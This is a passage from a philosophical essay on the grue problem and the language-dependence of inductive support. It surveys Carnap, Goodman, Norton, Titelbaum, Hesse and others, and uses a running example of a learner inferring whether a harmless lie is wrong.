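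3. Together they can express every purely qualitative property and relation there is. Carnap called this the requirement of completeness.
4. Properties are of three sorts. Expressing a purely qualitative property, such as a shade of blue, takes primitive predicates but no names of individual things or positions. Expressing a purely positional one, such as being position 23, takes names but no primitive predicates. Expressing a mixed one, such as being red and not being number 28, takes both.
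5. Purely qualitative properties are projectible and purely positional ones are not. Mixed ones probably are not either, though Carnap said this needed further investigation.

S is mixed because it combines the word "red" with a date, VE day. Carnap ruled that S could not be primitive, even if English had a short word for it. It has to be defined from "red" and the date, and the calculation done in the language with R, where the hundredth marble has a probability of only 1/101 of being S.

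This gives the right answer about the marbles, but the second and third premises are hard to apply. Carnap admitted that it is often hard to tell whether a property is simple. He counted being a dog as complex, though people recognise dogs at a glance, and said the same of ravens, milk and brothers. By that standard "is a lie" is complex too, since it involves what the speaker believes and what the hearer is supposed to believe. "Is harmful" is unlikely to be simpler. A learner of moral verdicts would have to break both down into components before making any predictions.

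Nobody could check whether a language is complete, and a complete one would weaken the prediction it was meant to protect, because c* assigns that prediction a lower probability as predicates are added. With just ten independent qualities, the probability that the hundredth marble is red would be only about 0.54, unless λ were fixed.

In *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, Thorn and Schurz (2024) find the test of being qualitative both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because it excludes "born in France", which names a place, even though a random sample of a club's members is a good guide to how many of them were born in France. It is too lax because it admits predicates that lead to bad predictions. Suppose that no two marbles weigh exactly the same. An observer can list the exact weights of the ninety-nine red ones and form the predicate "has one of these weights or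 is blue". This predicate names no time, place or individual, and every marble so far satisfies it. But the next marble almost certainly has a different weight, so projecting the predicate means predicting that it will be blue.

Carnap's test doesn't help with the guest's lie either. It excludes "wrong-for-now", because that predicate mentions midnight tonight, but it classifies "is a lie", "is harmful" and "paired" all as qualitative. It therefore gives no basis for choosing between lying and harm.

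### Goodman's rejoinders

Goodman's first rejoinder, published alongside Carnap's paper in 1947, concerned simplicity. He wrote that he could make no sense of a property being unanalysable in itself. Whether a property is analysable depends on the method of analysis and on what else is under discussion, just as whether a body is moving depends on the frame of reference. MacBride reports that in 1948 Carnap confessed to "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and absolute completeness, and hoped to replace both with relative notions.

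Goodman's better-known rejoinder came in 1955. The definition of "grue" in terms of green and blue mentions a time, but a speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Goodman concluded that whether a predicate is qualitative depends entirely on the language one starts from. He also doubted that anyone could recognise a qualitative predicate without first asking whether it behaved well in inductions, in which case the test would be circular. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, considers the argument from grue and bleen the more damaging of the two.

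MacBride disagrees, and seems right on this point. The symmetrical definitions show that one can state when "green" applies by using "grue" and "bleen". They do not show that the property green is itself complex, and Carnap's 1947 claim was about properties. He could have accepted all of Goodman's definitions and still insisted that green is simple and grue is not. But he would then have had to explain what makes a property simple in every language, which was Goodman's original complaint. Carnap gave up his distinction, though David Lewis later defended a comparable one between natural properties and others.

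### Choosing a framework

Carnap's last system of inductive logic appeared in 1971, the year after he died. It still restricts the primitive predicates, now to those he called purely descriptional, and commentators disagree about the basis for the restriction. MacBride records that Hilary Putnam accused Carnap of relying on a "metaphysical pointer" to the right predicates, while Richard Jeffrey, who worked with him, thought Carnap had abandoned the metaphysics of 1947 and now treated projectibility as a matter of semantics.

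Carnap's general philosophy suggests a more relaxed reading. For Carnap, a framework is a language together with its rules of inference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* notes that these rules could include an inductive logic. Groves (2015) argues in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!* that Carnap always saw the decision to adopt such a system as practical. People who expect red to continue adopt a language in which "red" is primitive, and then use the system to state their assumption exactly and work out its consequences. Groves grants that this does not justify the assumption, but replies that nobody else has justified it either and that Carnap never set out to.

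This is hard to fault as an account of what an inductive logic can do, but it gives little help to someone who has yet to choose a language. People usually choose a tool by how well it has worked, but an observer using R and an observer using S would have given the same probability to every draw up to VE day, so their records are identical. Working out which language will do better from now on requires an induction, which each observer will make in their own language, concluding that it will do better.

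### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution relied on how often predicates had been used in past predictions. People have made many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so he called "green" the better entrenched predicate. When two hypotheses conflict, he held, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates.

Many philosophers think this treats an accident of history as a reason. Dorst replies that they have mistaken Goodman's aim, which was to find a rule that describes the inferences people accept. According to Goodman, people amend a rule when it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. He thought that once the rules and inferences agree, they need no further justification, and that none is available.

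Dorst's better objection starts from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. This person's past sums don't show that they meant plus rather than quus by "plus". Similarly, people have so far applied the word "green" only to things examined before t, and the record of those uses would be the same if the word had always meant grue. We therefore can't tell from the record which predicate is entrenched unless we already know how the word extends to new cases. Dorst concludes that, by Goodman's own standards, facts about entrenchment are no easier to get at than facts about which classes matter in nature, but leaves open whether to accept those standards.

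Anyone who takes the meaning of ordinary words for granted can still use the rule, and it helps somewhat with the moral example. It rules out "paired" and "wrong-for-now", which nobody used before philosophers invented them as examples. But people have made moral generalisations about both lying and harm for as long as there are records, so entrenchment can't help a learner choose between them when deciding about the soup.

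### Norton's argument from symmetry

Norton (2004) points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that the idea that a pattern can continue in many ways was already familiar in 1955. Hume had observed that bread has always nourished us but might stop doing so. Goodman added an argument that no method could choose between the continuations. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns the definitions of grue and bleen into those of green and blue, and vice versa. Any argument in favour of green therefore has an exact counterpart in favour of grue.

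Norton replies that this works only if the symmetry is perfect, and in ordinary circumstances it isn't. A grue emerald examined before t reflects light of a different wavelength than one first examined afterwards. A method of induction may use facts like this to treat the two predicates differently.

A speaker of the grue language could restore the symmetry by redefining wavelength, pigments, instrument readings and everything else that science mentions in the same way. The result would be two complete descriptions of the world that are identical except for some exchanged words, and physicists usually take such a pair to describe a single situation. For example, adding the same constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes the numbers but not the path of any object. Likewise, "all emeralds are green" in one total science and "all emeralds are grue" in the other may state the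 same fact. Norton allows that they may not. In that case, no sentence could express the difference, and nobody should expect a theory of induction to detect it.

On this account, grue defeats only methods that cannot use the facts that break the symmetry. Norton's main example is the bare rule that if some As are B, then probably all As are B. Carnap's language with one predicate has the same limitation, because R and S are perfectly symmetrical in that language, which can express nothing else.

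The weak point is that a difference between green and grue does not by itself favour green. Someone looking at a newly dug emerald must also know the date to tell whether it is grue. That counts against grue only for a learner who already prefers predicates that can be applied without knowing the date. Norton says that the question of how methods use such facts, and how well, belongs to the old problem of induction and not to his paper. He has shown that a choice is possible, but the learner still needs an inductive bias to make it.

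### Learners with no history of word use

All these answers came from people whose language already included "green". Thorn and Schurz imagine an agent whose senses present things directly as grue or bleen, and who must use the date to work out whether they are green. They use this example against Wolfgang Freitag's proposal to reject a projection if the evidence for it depends on knowing that the observed cases have some feature that no other cases share, such as having been examined before t. The proposal rules out projecting grue for human observers, but for the imagined agent it rules out projecting green, because that agent knows its emeralds are green only by knowing when it examined them.

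Carnap's 1947 requirements would not help the agent either, because it could apply them only if it knew which of its features were simple, and grue would seem as simple to it as green does to us. If the choice of a framework is practical, then whoever builds the agent makes that choice, knowingly or not. Entrenchment cannot favor any predicate at the start, because none has been used yet. The agent would later build up a record of use, but that record would only reflect the predicates it happened to start with.

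Of these answers, only Norton's gives the agent something to do, which is to collect other kinds of facts. For moral verdicts, the agent would find out who complains about an act, who apologises, and what reasons the judges give. These facts could separate lying from harm, provided the agent already has some idea of how they bear on wrongness.

Thorn and Schurz's own solution depends on how the learner gets its sample. Suppose there are 1,000 emeralds, 900 green and 100 blue, and someone examines a random 100 of them before t. About 90 of those will be green, and therefore grue. Of the remaining 900, about 810 are green and 90 are blue, so about 10 per cent are grue. Projecting "green" from the sample gives roughly the right frequency for the rest, while projecting "grue" gives one that is far too high. The argument assumes that the emeralds would have had the same colours whichever 100 the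 person had picked. Thorn and Schurz call this domain stability and define it in terms of intrinsic properties, which depend only on the thing itself and its parts. A speaker of the grue language could dispute which properties are intrinsic, much as Goodman disputed which are simple.

Someone who does accept it has a reason to project "green" that does not depend on the history of English. That reason does not apply to the guest's lie, because the sampling was not random. A random selection of human acts would soon have included some harmless lies, but the judges in the example have never ruled on one.

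## Whether evidential support can be independent of language

Carnap and Goodman both tried to say which predicates a learner should project. Other philosophers looked for a method that gives the same answer whichever predicates the learner uses, so that nobody would have to choose. How far this is possible depends on which changes of language must leave the answer unchanged.

### Which changes Carnap's systems survive

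The table lists five changes of language and compares c* with the version of Carnap's formula in which λ stays fixed.

| Change | Example | c* | Fixed λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two predicates trade places | "blue" and "rough" swap throughout the evidence and the prediction | same answer | same answer |
| New predicates mark out the same cells | "matched" replaces "rough" | same answer | same answer |
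| The language gains a yes-or-no predicate | "rough" joins "blue" | different | same answer |
| One kind divides into several | "not blue" becomes "red" and "green" | different | different |
| The new predicate depends on a date or a name | S replaces "red" | different | different |

Kließ and Paris (2013), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, note that Carnap accepted the first kind of invariance because he thought the names we give to things and predicates should not affect probabilities. His methods also pass the second test. *Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic* (Paris and Vencovská 2018) says that, for one-place predicates, this invariance under translation amounts to treating all cells alike. Landes, Paris and Vencovská (2008), in *Language Invariance and Spectrum Exchangeability in Inductive Logic*, say that it follows from a postulate that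 Johnson and Carnap both advocated.

If a logician treats all cells alike, partial likeness to past acts counts for nothing, as in the example of the guest's lie. A logician could instead let likeness count, and measure it by the number of primitive predicates on which two cells differ. But David Miller showed in 1974, with an example about the weather, that this number changes under translation. Paris and Vencovska (2017), in *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example*, worked out exactly which rearrangements of the cells a translation can produce.

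Even within one language, it is hard to make evidential support depend on similarity. Paris and Vencovská describe a principle by which evidence about a nearer cell always gives more support than evidence about a more distant one. Suppose probabilities must also stay the same when we swap two individuals, two predicates, or a predicate and its negation. Only a handful of probability functions meet all these conditions in a language with two predicates, and none does in a language with three or more, such as the moral example with "lie", "harmful" and "wrong".

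### Salmon's defence of the observed frequency

Hans Reichenbach recommended the straight rule, which estimates the long-run frequency of B among As as m/n when m of the n observed As are B. He argued that if the observed frequency approaches a limit, the estimates will approach it too. But many other rules also have this property, including Carnap's formula for any fixed λ.

Salmon (1963), in *On Vindicating Induction*, used a criterion of linguistic invariance to eliminate alternatives to the straight rule, arguing that they lead to contradictions. In French's urn example, Carnap's formula gives "blue" a different probability depending on whether the language divides the other balls into red and green. The straight rule gives 4/6 either way, because four of the six balls were blue.

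Hacking (1965) found this conclusion so remarkable that he raised some difficulties for it in *Salmon's Vindication*. He restated the argument as the claim that convergence and independence of language are together enough to justify the straight rule. But other rules also meet both conditions. For example, an observer could use only the frequency in the second half of the sample. That estimate also approaches the long-run frequency, and it stays the same however the observer divides up the other colours. Excluding this rule requires assuming that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which is an assumption about the world, not about language.

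The straight rule also fails the last test in the table. After ninety-nine red marbles, it sets the long-run frequencies of red and S at 1, though no marble drawn after VE day can be both red and S. Salmon replied that the rule is consistent if we suitably restrict the predicates. So he rejected the competing rules because their answers vary between languages, but kept the straight rule by excluding the languages in which its answers conflict.

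The rule also doesn't help with the guest. Even if the result is the same however we describe B, we still have to choose whether the class A we count in is lies, harmless acts or harmless lies.

### Hacking's narrower logic

In 1969 Hacking proposed changing Carnap's systems instead. Carnap's later work assigned probabilities to the elements of a model rather than to sentences, but Hacking pointed out that this only replaced a dependence on primitive predicates with a dependence on primitive properties. His remedy drew on a separate criticism, that Carnap's c(h, e) has a value for every pair of hypothesis and evidence, including many in which the evidence gives no basis for judging the hypothesis. Hacking sketched a logic in which c(h, e) has a value only when e bears on h, and within those limits he gave versions of Carnap's systems that do not depend on the choice of primitives.

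A narrower scope could help in the marble example. If a calculation about colour may use only distinctions of colour, adding "rough" to the language cannot change the result. A logic of this kind might also assign no probability to the claim that the guest's lie is wrong, where Carnap's assigned 1/2 or 1/3 depending on the number of possible verdicts. Assigning none seems more honest. But someone has to decide which evidence bears on which hypothesis, and an observer who uses S will think that ninety-nine S marbles bear on whether the next one is S.

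### Language invariance as an axiom

Jeff Paris, Alena Vencovská and others in Manchester have made language invariance an axiom. They work in pure inductive logic, the study of what probabilities a rational agent could assign to sentences whose predicates have no meaning for the agent. According to Landes and colleagues, the motive for the axiom is that no language already contains every predicate, so beliefs formed in one language should be extendable to a larger one.

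In Kließ and Paris's version, a probability function satisfies the axiom if it belongs to a family with one function for each finite language, and any two members of the family agree on all the sentences their languages share. Every member must also assign a sentence the same probability after predicates are swapped. Without this condition, the axiom would exclude very little. Kließ and Paris note that every function that treats individuals as independent, so that observing some never changes the probabilities for others, could then be extended by arbitrary choices whenever predicates were added to the language.

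Each function in Carnap's continuum satisfies the axiom. This is consistent with the table because λ stays the same throughout a family, whereas c* ties λ to the number of cells. A learner who uses c* therefore moves to a different family whenever the language gains a predicate.

The axiom excludes some opinions. For example, the predicates "blue" and "rough" define four cells, or possible kinds of marble. A learner might treat all cells alike and be certain that marbles come in exactly two of these kinds. Landes and colleagues' results imply that nobody can extend this opinion to all larger languages while still treating cells alike. In a larger language, the two kinds might differ only in a new predicate, such as "heavy", and would then count as one kind in the original language.

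Paris and Vencovská also consider a much stronger principle, which gives two sentences the same probability whenever a symmetry of the whole system of sentences takes one to the other. If the language has only one-place predicates, only one probability function satisfies this principle. It is Carnap's limiting case of λ = 0, in which all individuals are certain to fall in the same cell and each cell is equally likely to be that cell. After seeing one blue, rough marble, a learner with this function would be certain that all marbles were blue and rough. The learner of moral verdicts could not use the function, because the twenty acts were of two kinds and it would have given that evidence a probability of zero.

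### Fewest changes of mind

In a 1999 argument that does not use probabilities, Oliver Schulte evaluates a method by whether it eventually reaches the truth and by how many times it may have to withdraw a conjecture first. Suppose the only possible hypotheses are that all emeralds are green and, for each place in the order of examination, that emeralds examined before it are green and the rest are blue. A learner who starts with "all green" changes their mind at most once, when a blue emerald turns up.

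A learner who starts by predicting a switch from green to blue at the tenth emerald may have to change their conjecture twice. If the tenth is green, they must eventually conjecture "all green", or they would never reach the truth in a world without blue emeralds. If a blue emerald appears after that, they must change their conjecture again.

Translating into "grue" and "bleen" does not change these numbers, because the possible sequences and the moments when they diverge stay the same. Schulte's *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously* refers to a proof that his method is invariant under such translations for all inductive problems.

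David Chart objected that a different set of hypotheses reverses the recommendation. He added hypotheses on which emeralds are green, then blue for a while, then permanently green. To see the effect in a small case, let t be a fixed time and suppose the table lists all the possibilities.

| Emeralds | Changes of mind, starting from "all green" | Changes of mind, starting from "all grue" |
|---|---|---|
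| Green throughout | 0 | 1 |
| Green before t, blue from then on | 1 | 0 |
| Green before t, then blue for some period, then green for good | 2 | 1 |

Now the learner who starts with "all grue" never needs more than one change, and the learner who starts with "all green" may need two. Schulte granted that Chart's construction was correct, but replied that his method chooses between hypotheses that someone already takes seriously, and that he had never claimed to say which hypotheses deserve to be taken seriously. His view is consistent, but it makes the recommended inference depend on the set of hypotheses as well as on the evidence. His method also gives no reason to start with "lies are wrong" rather than "harmful acts are wrong". If those are the only two candidates, the first verdict on a harmless lie will decide between them, so a learner who starts with either one needs at most one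 change.

### What Titelbaum's theorem assumes

Each of these methods needed something besides the evidence, whether a restriction on predicates, a view of what is relevant or a set of serious hypotheses. Titelbaum's General Result shows that this was unavoidable.

The theorem concerns evidential favouring, the relation f(h1, h2, e) that holds when evidence e favours hypothesis h1 over hypothesis h2. Titelbaum assumes that this relation is objective, meaning that it doesn't vary with facts about the person who has the evidence. He also assumes that if e favours h1 over h2, it does not favour h2 over h1. He assumes little else. Favouring need not come in degrees or rank every pair of hypotheses. For example, someone may have a lot of evidence about who will win a basketball championship and who will run for president, without that evidence favouring a prediction about one over a prediction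 about the other.

A relation of evidence e favouring hypothesis h1 over hypothesis h2 is substantive if it holds in at least one case where the three are logically independent, so that every combination of truth and falsity among them is possible. Most everyday inferences are of this kind. For example, the evidence that the sun has always risen favours the hypothesis that it will rise tomorrow over the hypothesis that a giant Cadillac will come over the horizon instead, but it entails neither.

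Two conditions on languages keep the theorem fair to formal methods:

- A language is adequate for some statements if it can express whatever structure matters to the support between them. A language with one unanalysed letter for "the first thousand emeralds were green" and another for "the next emerald will be green" is too poor. Any language that can express everything in an adequate language is also adequate.
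- A language is faithful if every possible world fits exactly one state-description, every state-description fits at least one possible world, and the meanings of other sentences are built up from these. Entailments between sentences then match entailments between the propositions they express. A language with "red all over" and "blue all over" as primitives is not faithful, because some of its state-descriptions are impossible.

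Identical treatment of predicate permutations is a requirement on favouring in any adequate and faithful language. If e favours h1 over h2, and we rearrange the predicates in the same way in all three sentences, the new e must favour the new h1 over the new h2. A method that violates this requirement treats some properties better than others before there is any evidence.

The proof also assumes the availability of independent properties, which means that a faithful language can always be given another predicate logically independent of those it already has. Titelbaum's example is the decimal digits of an object's mass in grams. One predicate could apply when the first digit after the decimal point is 3, another could concern the second digit, and so on without end.

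Given this supply of properties, the General Result is that no favouring relation can both be substantive and treat predicate permutations identically.

### The simplest case

Let the hypotheses h1 and h2 be Fa and Ga, and let the evidence e be Ia, where each statement attributes a property to the object a. Suppose that Ia favours Fa over Ga. Swapping F and G exchanges the hypotheses but doesn't change Ia, so if the predicates are treated identically, Ia must also favour Ga over Fa. Evidence can't favour each of two hypotheses over the other, so under identical treatment Ia favours neither.

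The two moral rules can be swapped just as easily. Every act so far was either both a lie and harmful or neither, so exchanging "lie" and "harmful" throughout leaves the evidence unchanged but turns "an act is wrong if and only if it is a lie" into "an act is wrong if and only if it is harmful", and vice versa. (Titelbaum's languages have no word for "all", but for a finite list of acts each rule is a long conjunction.) These verdicts therefore give a learner who treats the two predicates identically no reason to prefer either rule.

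### A case with no obvious symmetry

Most pairs of hypotheses are not symmetric in this way. Titelbaum gives the example of a random draw from the numbers 1 to 10. Evidence that the result was between 1 and 5 seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", because three of the five remaining results are odd and only two are between 4 and 7.

The proof constructs a language in which swapping predicates exchanges even these hypotheses. The swap must pair each result for which only "odd" is true with one for which only "4 to 7" is true, and the evidence must be either true for both results or false for both. Where the evidence is false, there is one result of each kind, so 9 can pair with 6. Where it is true, there are two results of the first kind, 1 and 3, but only one of the second, 4.

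The remedy is to split the 4. An independent property, such as which hand drew the ball, divides it into "4, left hand" and "4, right hand", while 1 and 3 stay whole. A new language with the four predicates F, G, B1 and B2 has sixteen state-descriptions, and we can assign six of them like this:

| F but not G | G but not F | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, left hand | 1 | yes | yes |
| 4, right hand | 3 | yes | no |
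| 6 | 9 | no | yes |

The results 2, 5 and 7 receive three of the descriptions that include both F and G, so swapping F and G does not change them. Seven descriptions remain for 8 and 10, and further independent properties can divide these descriptions as finely as necessary. Every statement about which number came up has a translation in the new language. The swap exchanges the first two columns of the table, which turns "odd" into "4 to 7" and vice versa. The evidence, "1 to 5", stays the same, so by the argument of the simplest case it favours neither hypothesis.

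Titelbaum proves that a construction of this kind exists for any three logically independent statements. Where the numbers of state-descriptions don't match, he splits some until they do, which is always possible because there are enough independent properties.

The objection that F is a ridiculous predicate and that splitting only the 4 is unfair may be right, but it depends on a prior view about which divisions are fair. The count of three results against two also depended on such a view, because it treated the ten numbers as the basic possibilities. Norton (2010) discusses the requirement that deductive relations among propositions completely determine the strength of inductive support. Those relations are enough to produce a count if the list of basic possibilities is fixed, but logic does not fix the list.

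### What the theorem proves

The draw may still give someone a reason to expect an odd number, but the theorem shows that any such reason depends on something besides the evidence, such as a preferred language, a list of special properties or a prior. In *Symmetry and Evidential Support* (2011), Titelbaum concluded that formal theories of favouring must fail because they inevitably depend on language.

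The proof covers hypotheses that exclude each other, but not a pair that exhausts the possibilities, such as "the guest's lie is wrong" and "the guest's lie is not wrong". Rearranging predicates cannot turn a statement into its own negation, because it never changes the state-description that affirms every predicate. To cover such pairs, the proof would also have to assume that a predicate and its negation are treated identically.

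Titelbaum thinks the best objection to his argument is that his languages are too simple. They contain no quantifiers, no terms for possibility and no predicates of predicates, so they cannot express the observation that two colours look alike. Evidence that includes such observations might favour hypotheses without any bias. He replies that evidence would then never favour any hypothesis for a creature with only simple evidence, which he finds hard to believe. This gives a reason to doubt the objection but does not refute it, and he leaves extending the argument to richer languages as the next technical step.

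### An argument in seven steps

Titelbaum uses the theorem to argue that three common beliefs about evidence cannot all be true. They are steps 1, 2 and 4.

1. Evidence sometimes favours one hypothesis over another when all three are logically independent.
2. In some of these cases, people can tell that it does.
3. They can tell this only if they can tell that certain properties are special, or something equivalent. This follows from the theorem.
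4. Which properties are special is an empirical question, and people's evidence does not entail the answer.
5. So people can tell which properties are special only if they can tell which of several independent hypotheses their evidence favours.
6. Steps 3 and 5 form a circle, so people can do neither.
7. So there are no cases in which evidence favours one independent hypothesis over another and people can tell that it does, which contradicts steps 1 and 2.

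We cannot break the circle by looking for the simplest theory or the best explanation of the evidence and reading the special properties off that. Any procedure of this kind takes in evidence and two hypotheses and judges which hypothesis the evidence favours, so the theorem applies to it too. If its judgements go beyond entailment, it must have favoured some properties from the start.

Goodman's mutual adjustment of rules and inferences has the same difficulty. Suppose one person begins with "green" on their list of special properties and another begins with "grue", but they otherwise start from matching opinions. If they reach different results, the outcome depends on which list each started with. Titelbaum proves in a corollary that if both end by projecting "green", the adjustment process itself must have treated the two properties differently.

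### Three ways out

Someone who rejects step 4 holds that people can know which properties are special without relying on observation. In support of this, nobody needed an experiment to see something wrong with grue, and some philosophers already accept a priori grounds for believing that nature is regular. Titelbaum replies that this belief is no use until we know which regularities to expect. We can't identify them just by rejecting predicates with complicated definitions. "At home" applied to three different addresses while he was a graduate student, but he could safely predict every day that he would be at home by the end of it. Judgements about what is natural have also changed since Aristotle's followers thought that lifeless things naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it.

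He admits he cannot prove such knowledge impossible. It may be more plausible in ethics than in physics, since many people think they can know by reflection that harm matters. But then we would decide what to think of the guest by reflection, and the twenty verdicts would contribute very little.

Rejecting step 2 leads to what Titelbaum calls hard externalism. On this view, some properties really are special and evidence favours some hypotheses because of them, but people cannot determine when it does. Evolution and science have probably given us a list of properties close to the true one, so our predictions may be reliable even though we can't verify the list. Externalists similarly hold that eyesight can justify beliefs in people who have never tested it.

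Titelbaum finds this hard to reconcile with the history of astronomy. The followers of Copernicus could tell that their evidence supported a sun-centred system, although their list of basic astronomical properties was badly wrong. He also imagines Roxy, an eighteenth-century chemist whose evidence does not favour the oxygen theory over its rival, the phlogiston theory. Because oxygen is in fact a natural kind, a hard externalist must allow her to predict the results of many imaginary experiments in terms of oxygen. She could then count these predictions as support for the oxygen theory without running any of the experiments. Titelbaum does not expect this to persuade committed externalists, who have answers to similar puzzles. But even if they are right, a learner who is unsure how to extend "wrong" gets no guidance from a relation that nobody can detect.

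Titelbaum himself rejects step 1 and argues that favouring depends on the agent as well as on the evidence and the two hypotheses. The additional factor might be a native language, a theory of which properties are natural, or a prior. He uses subjective Bayesianism as his example because it lets priors differ from person to person but has strict rules for what each person should conclude from new evidence. On this view the theorem is to be expected, whereas the other views have to be made to accommodate it. The view also describes science as a process that people continue from wherever they happen to be, using each new result to work out where to go next. Carnap's frameworks fit it fairly well, since he held that a statement of the degree of confirmation is true or false according to the rules of a chosen framework.

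Titelbaum's view requires giving up what the philosopher Roger White calls Uniqueness, the thesis that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition. *In Defense of Conditional Uniqueness* describes the thesis as relying on an abstract relation of support between evidence and proposition, and subjectivists deny that such a relation exists without some contribution from the agent. Titelbaum accepts that people with the same evidence may be rationally required to disagree. If one person's prior strongly favours rules about lying and another's strongly favours rules about harm, both can hear the same twenty verdicts and reason without error, yet only one of them should condemn the guest.

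## Similarity and natural properties

Carnap's c* assigned a probability of 1/2 to the guest's harmless lie being wrong because the judges had never ruled on an act with that combination of features. Most people faced with a new combination would look for the known cases most similar to it. A learner can do the same only if it has some measure of similarity.

### Hesse's criticism of Carnap

Carnap described inference by analogy as concluding that, because two things share certain properties and one has a further property, the other has it too. Hesse objected in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* that analogies traditionally involve differences as well. For example, the lie about the faulty brakes and the guest's lie about the soup are both lies, but only the lie about the brakes hurt someone.

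She argued that this gap affects every practical use of Carnap's system. No two ravens are alike in all the respects an observer could record, so an observer who records everything never sees a second instance of the same kind. Most of the differences may be causally irrelevant, but people learn which ones are irrelevant from earlier inductions, in which they had already ignored some differences.

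Building on work by Peter Achinstein, Hesse proved that all of Carnap's λ methods share this fault of c*. If an old case differs from the new one in any recorded respect, it leaves the probability at its initial value, however many properties the two have in common. Ignoring the differences doesn't give even a first approximation, because including them would return every probability to its initial value.

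Achinstein considered a prediction that the metal rhodium has some property. The evidence might be that platinum, a very similar metal, has the property, that oxygen, a dissimilar substance, has it, or that another substance as dissimilar as oxygen lacks it. Hesse wanted a theory in which the evidence about platinum supports the prediction most, the evidence about oxygen less, and the evidence about the third substance least. Carnap's methods did not distinguish between the three.

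In 1959 Carnap and Wolfgang Stegmüller published a possible repair that mixes two calculations. One treats each cell as a separate kind, as before. The other handles each predicate separately, as if "lie", "harmful" and "wrong" were unrelated, and multiplies the results. A parameter η (eta) sets the weight of the second calculation. Their formula covered two predicates. Hesse extended it to three and showed that it meets her conditions as long as both calculations have some weight.

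Suppose the judges have ruled on only one act. With η = 1/2 and λ = 2, Hesse's version gives these results for the guest's harmless lie.

| The one act judged so far | Verdict | Probability that the guest's lie is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lie | wrong | 77/102, about 0.75 |
| Harmful lie | wrong | 25/42, about 0.60 |
| Harmful act without a lie | wrong | 17/30, about 0.57 |
| Harmful act without a lie | acceptable | 13/30, about 0.43 |

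Under the unmixed λ method, the last three probabilities would all be 1/2.

This still doesn't settle the guest's case once the learner has heard all twenty verdicts. The calculation that handles predicates separately leaves out lying and harm and uses the overall share of wrong acts, ten out of twenty. The calculation by cells has no harmless lies to count. Both give 1/2, and so does any mixture of the two.

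### Mixtures of methods

In *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, Huttegger (2016) traces the difficulty with analogical inference to an assumption shared by Carnap and Johnson. They assumed that, apart from its starting value, the probability that the next thing is of a given kind depends only on the sample size and the number of things of that kind in the sample. How the rest of the sample divides among other kinds, whether similar or dissimilar to it, has no effect.

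Brian Skyrms dropped this assumption by mixing several Carnapian methods with different starting values. His example was a wheel of fortune, where a stop at one place should also raise the probability of the places next to it. To apply the same idea to the guest, suppose a learner gives weight 3/4 to the method that uses only "lie" and "wrong", and 1/4 to the method that uses only "harmful" and "wrong". The first method gives a probability of 11/12 that the guest did wrong and the second gives 1/12, so the mixture gives 17/24, or about 0.71.

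Both methods predicted the twenty verdicts equally well, so the weights stay at 3/4 and 1/4. But if the judges accept one harmless lie, the weight of the method based on lying drops to 3/14, and the probability that the next harmless lie is wrong falls to about 0.24. A learner who used only "lie" and "wrong" would still put that probability at 11/13, or about 0.85. The mixture therefore adjusts quickly once a relevant case arrives, but until then its answer reflects only the weights it started with.

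These mixtures keep exchangeability, so, as Huttegger points out, the influence of neighbouring kinds fades as observations accumulate. Other logicians, including Theo Kuipers and Ilkka Niiniluoto, made the influence more lasting by giving up exchangeability, but their predictions then need not approach the observed frequencies. Huttegger thinks this is acceptable where the kinds actually depend on one another, but finds the systems somewhat ad hoc because nobody has worked out which symmetries they assume.

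De Finetti took another approach. Someone who tosses two similar coins may think the order of each coin's tosses doesn't matter, without treating a toss of one as interchangeable with a toss of the other. Results from one coin still affect predictions about the other if the person's prior links their biases. Harmful and harmless lies could be treated like the two coins. De Finetti thought that how strongly to link two such groups was a personal judgement about the situation, which could not be derived from logic or from ignorance.

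### Attribute spaces

In his last system, published in two parts in 1971 and 1980, Carnap tried to give similarity a firmer basis. He drafted the relevant section, *The Attribute Space; Distance and Widths of Attributes*, in 1968, two years before he died. Jeffrey published the second part of the system in *Studies in Inductive Logic and Probability, Volume II*.

An attribute space is a geometric space in which each point stands for a precise quality, such as an exact shade of colour, and each predicate covers a region. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the system has one set of parameters for the widths of the regions and another for the similarity between them. Because orange is closer to red than to blue, observing an orange marble can raise the probability of red more than that of blue.

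Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Analogical reasoning* as the end of Carnap's long attempt to define inductive reasoning by the form of sentences alone. They use tools from cognitive science to work out the spaces he left undeveloped, and test the result on existing data about how people reason.

Colour suits this treatment because people largely agree about which shades look alike, but there is no comparable chart of which acts are alike. To place the guest's lie in an attribute space, the learner would have to know how far a harmful lie is from a harmless one, and whether that distance is greater than the distance between a harmless lie and a harmless truth.

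### Distances that depend on the predicates

The obvious way to measure these distances is to count the primitive predicates on which two acts differ. Like counting shared predicates, this gives different results when "lie" or "harmful" is replaced by "paired" (E), which applies to an act that is both a lie and harmful, or neither.

| Primitive predicates | Distance from the guest's lie to the wrong acts | Distance to the acceptable acts | Verdict of the nearer acts |
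|---|---|---|---|
| L, H | 1 | 1 | undecided |
| L, E | 1 | 2 | wrong |
| H, E | 2 | 1 | acceptable |

All three languages have the same four cells. We can picture the cells as the corners of a square, with neighbouring corners one step apart and opposite corners two steps apart. Changing the predicates moves the cells to different corners. With L and H, the wrong acts and the acceptable acts are at opposite corners, so the guest's lie is next to both. With L and E, the guest's lie is opposite the acceptable acts, and with H and E it is opposite the wrong ones.

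Carnap's c* gives the same answer, 1/2, in all three languages, so it favors neither outcome. A method that measures similarity by distance can favor one, but which one it favors may depend on which predicates are primitive.

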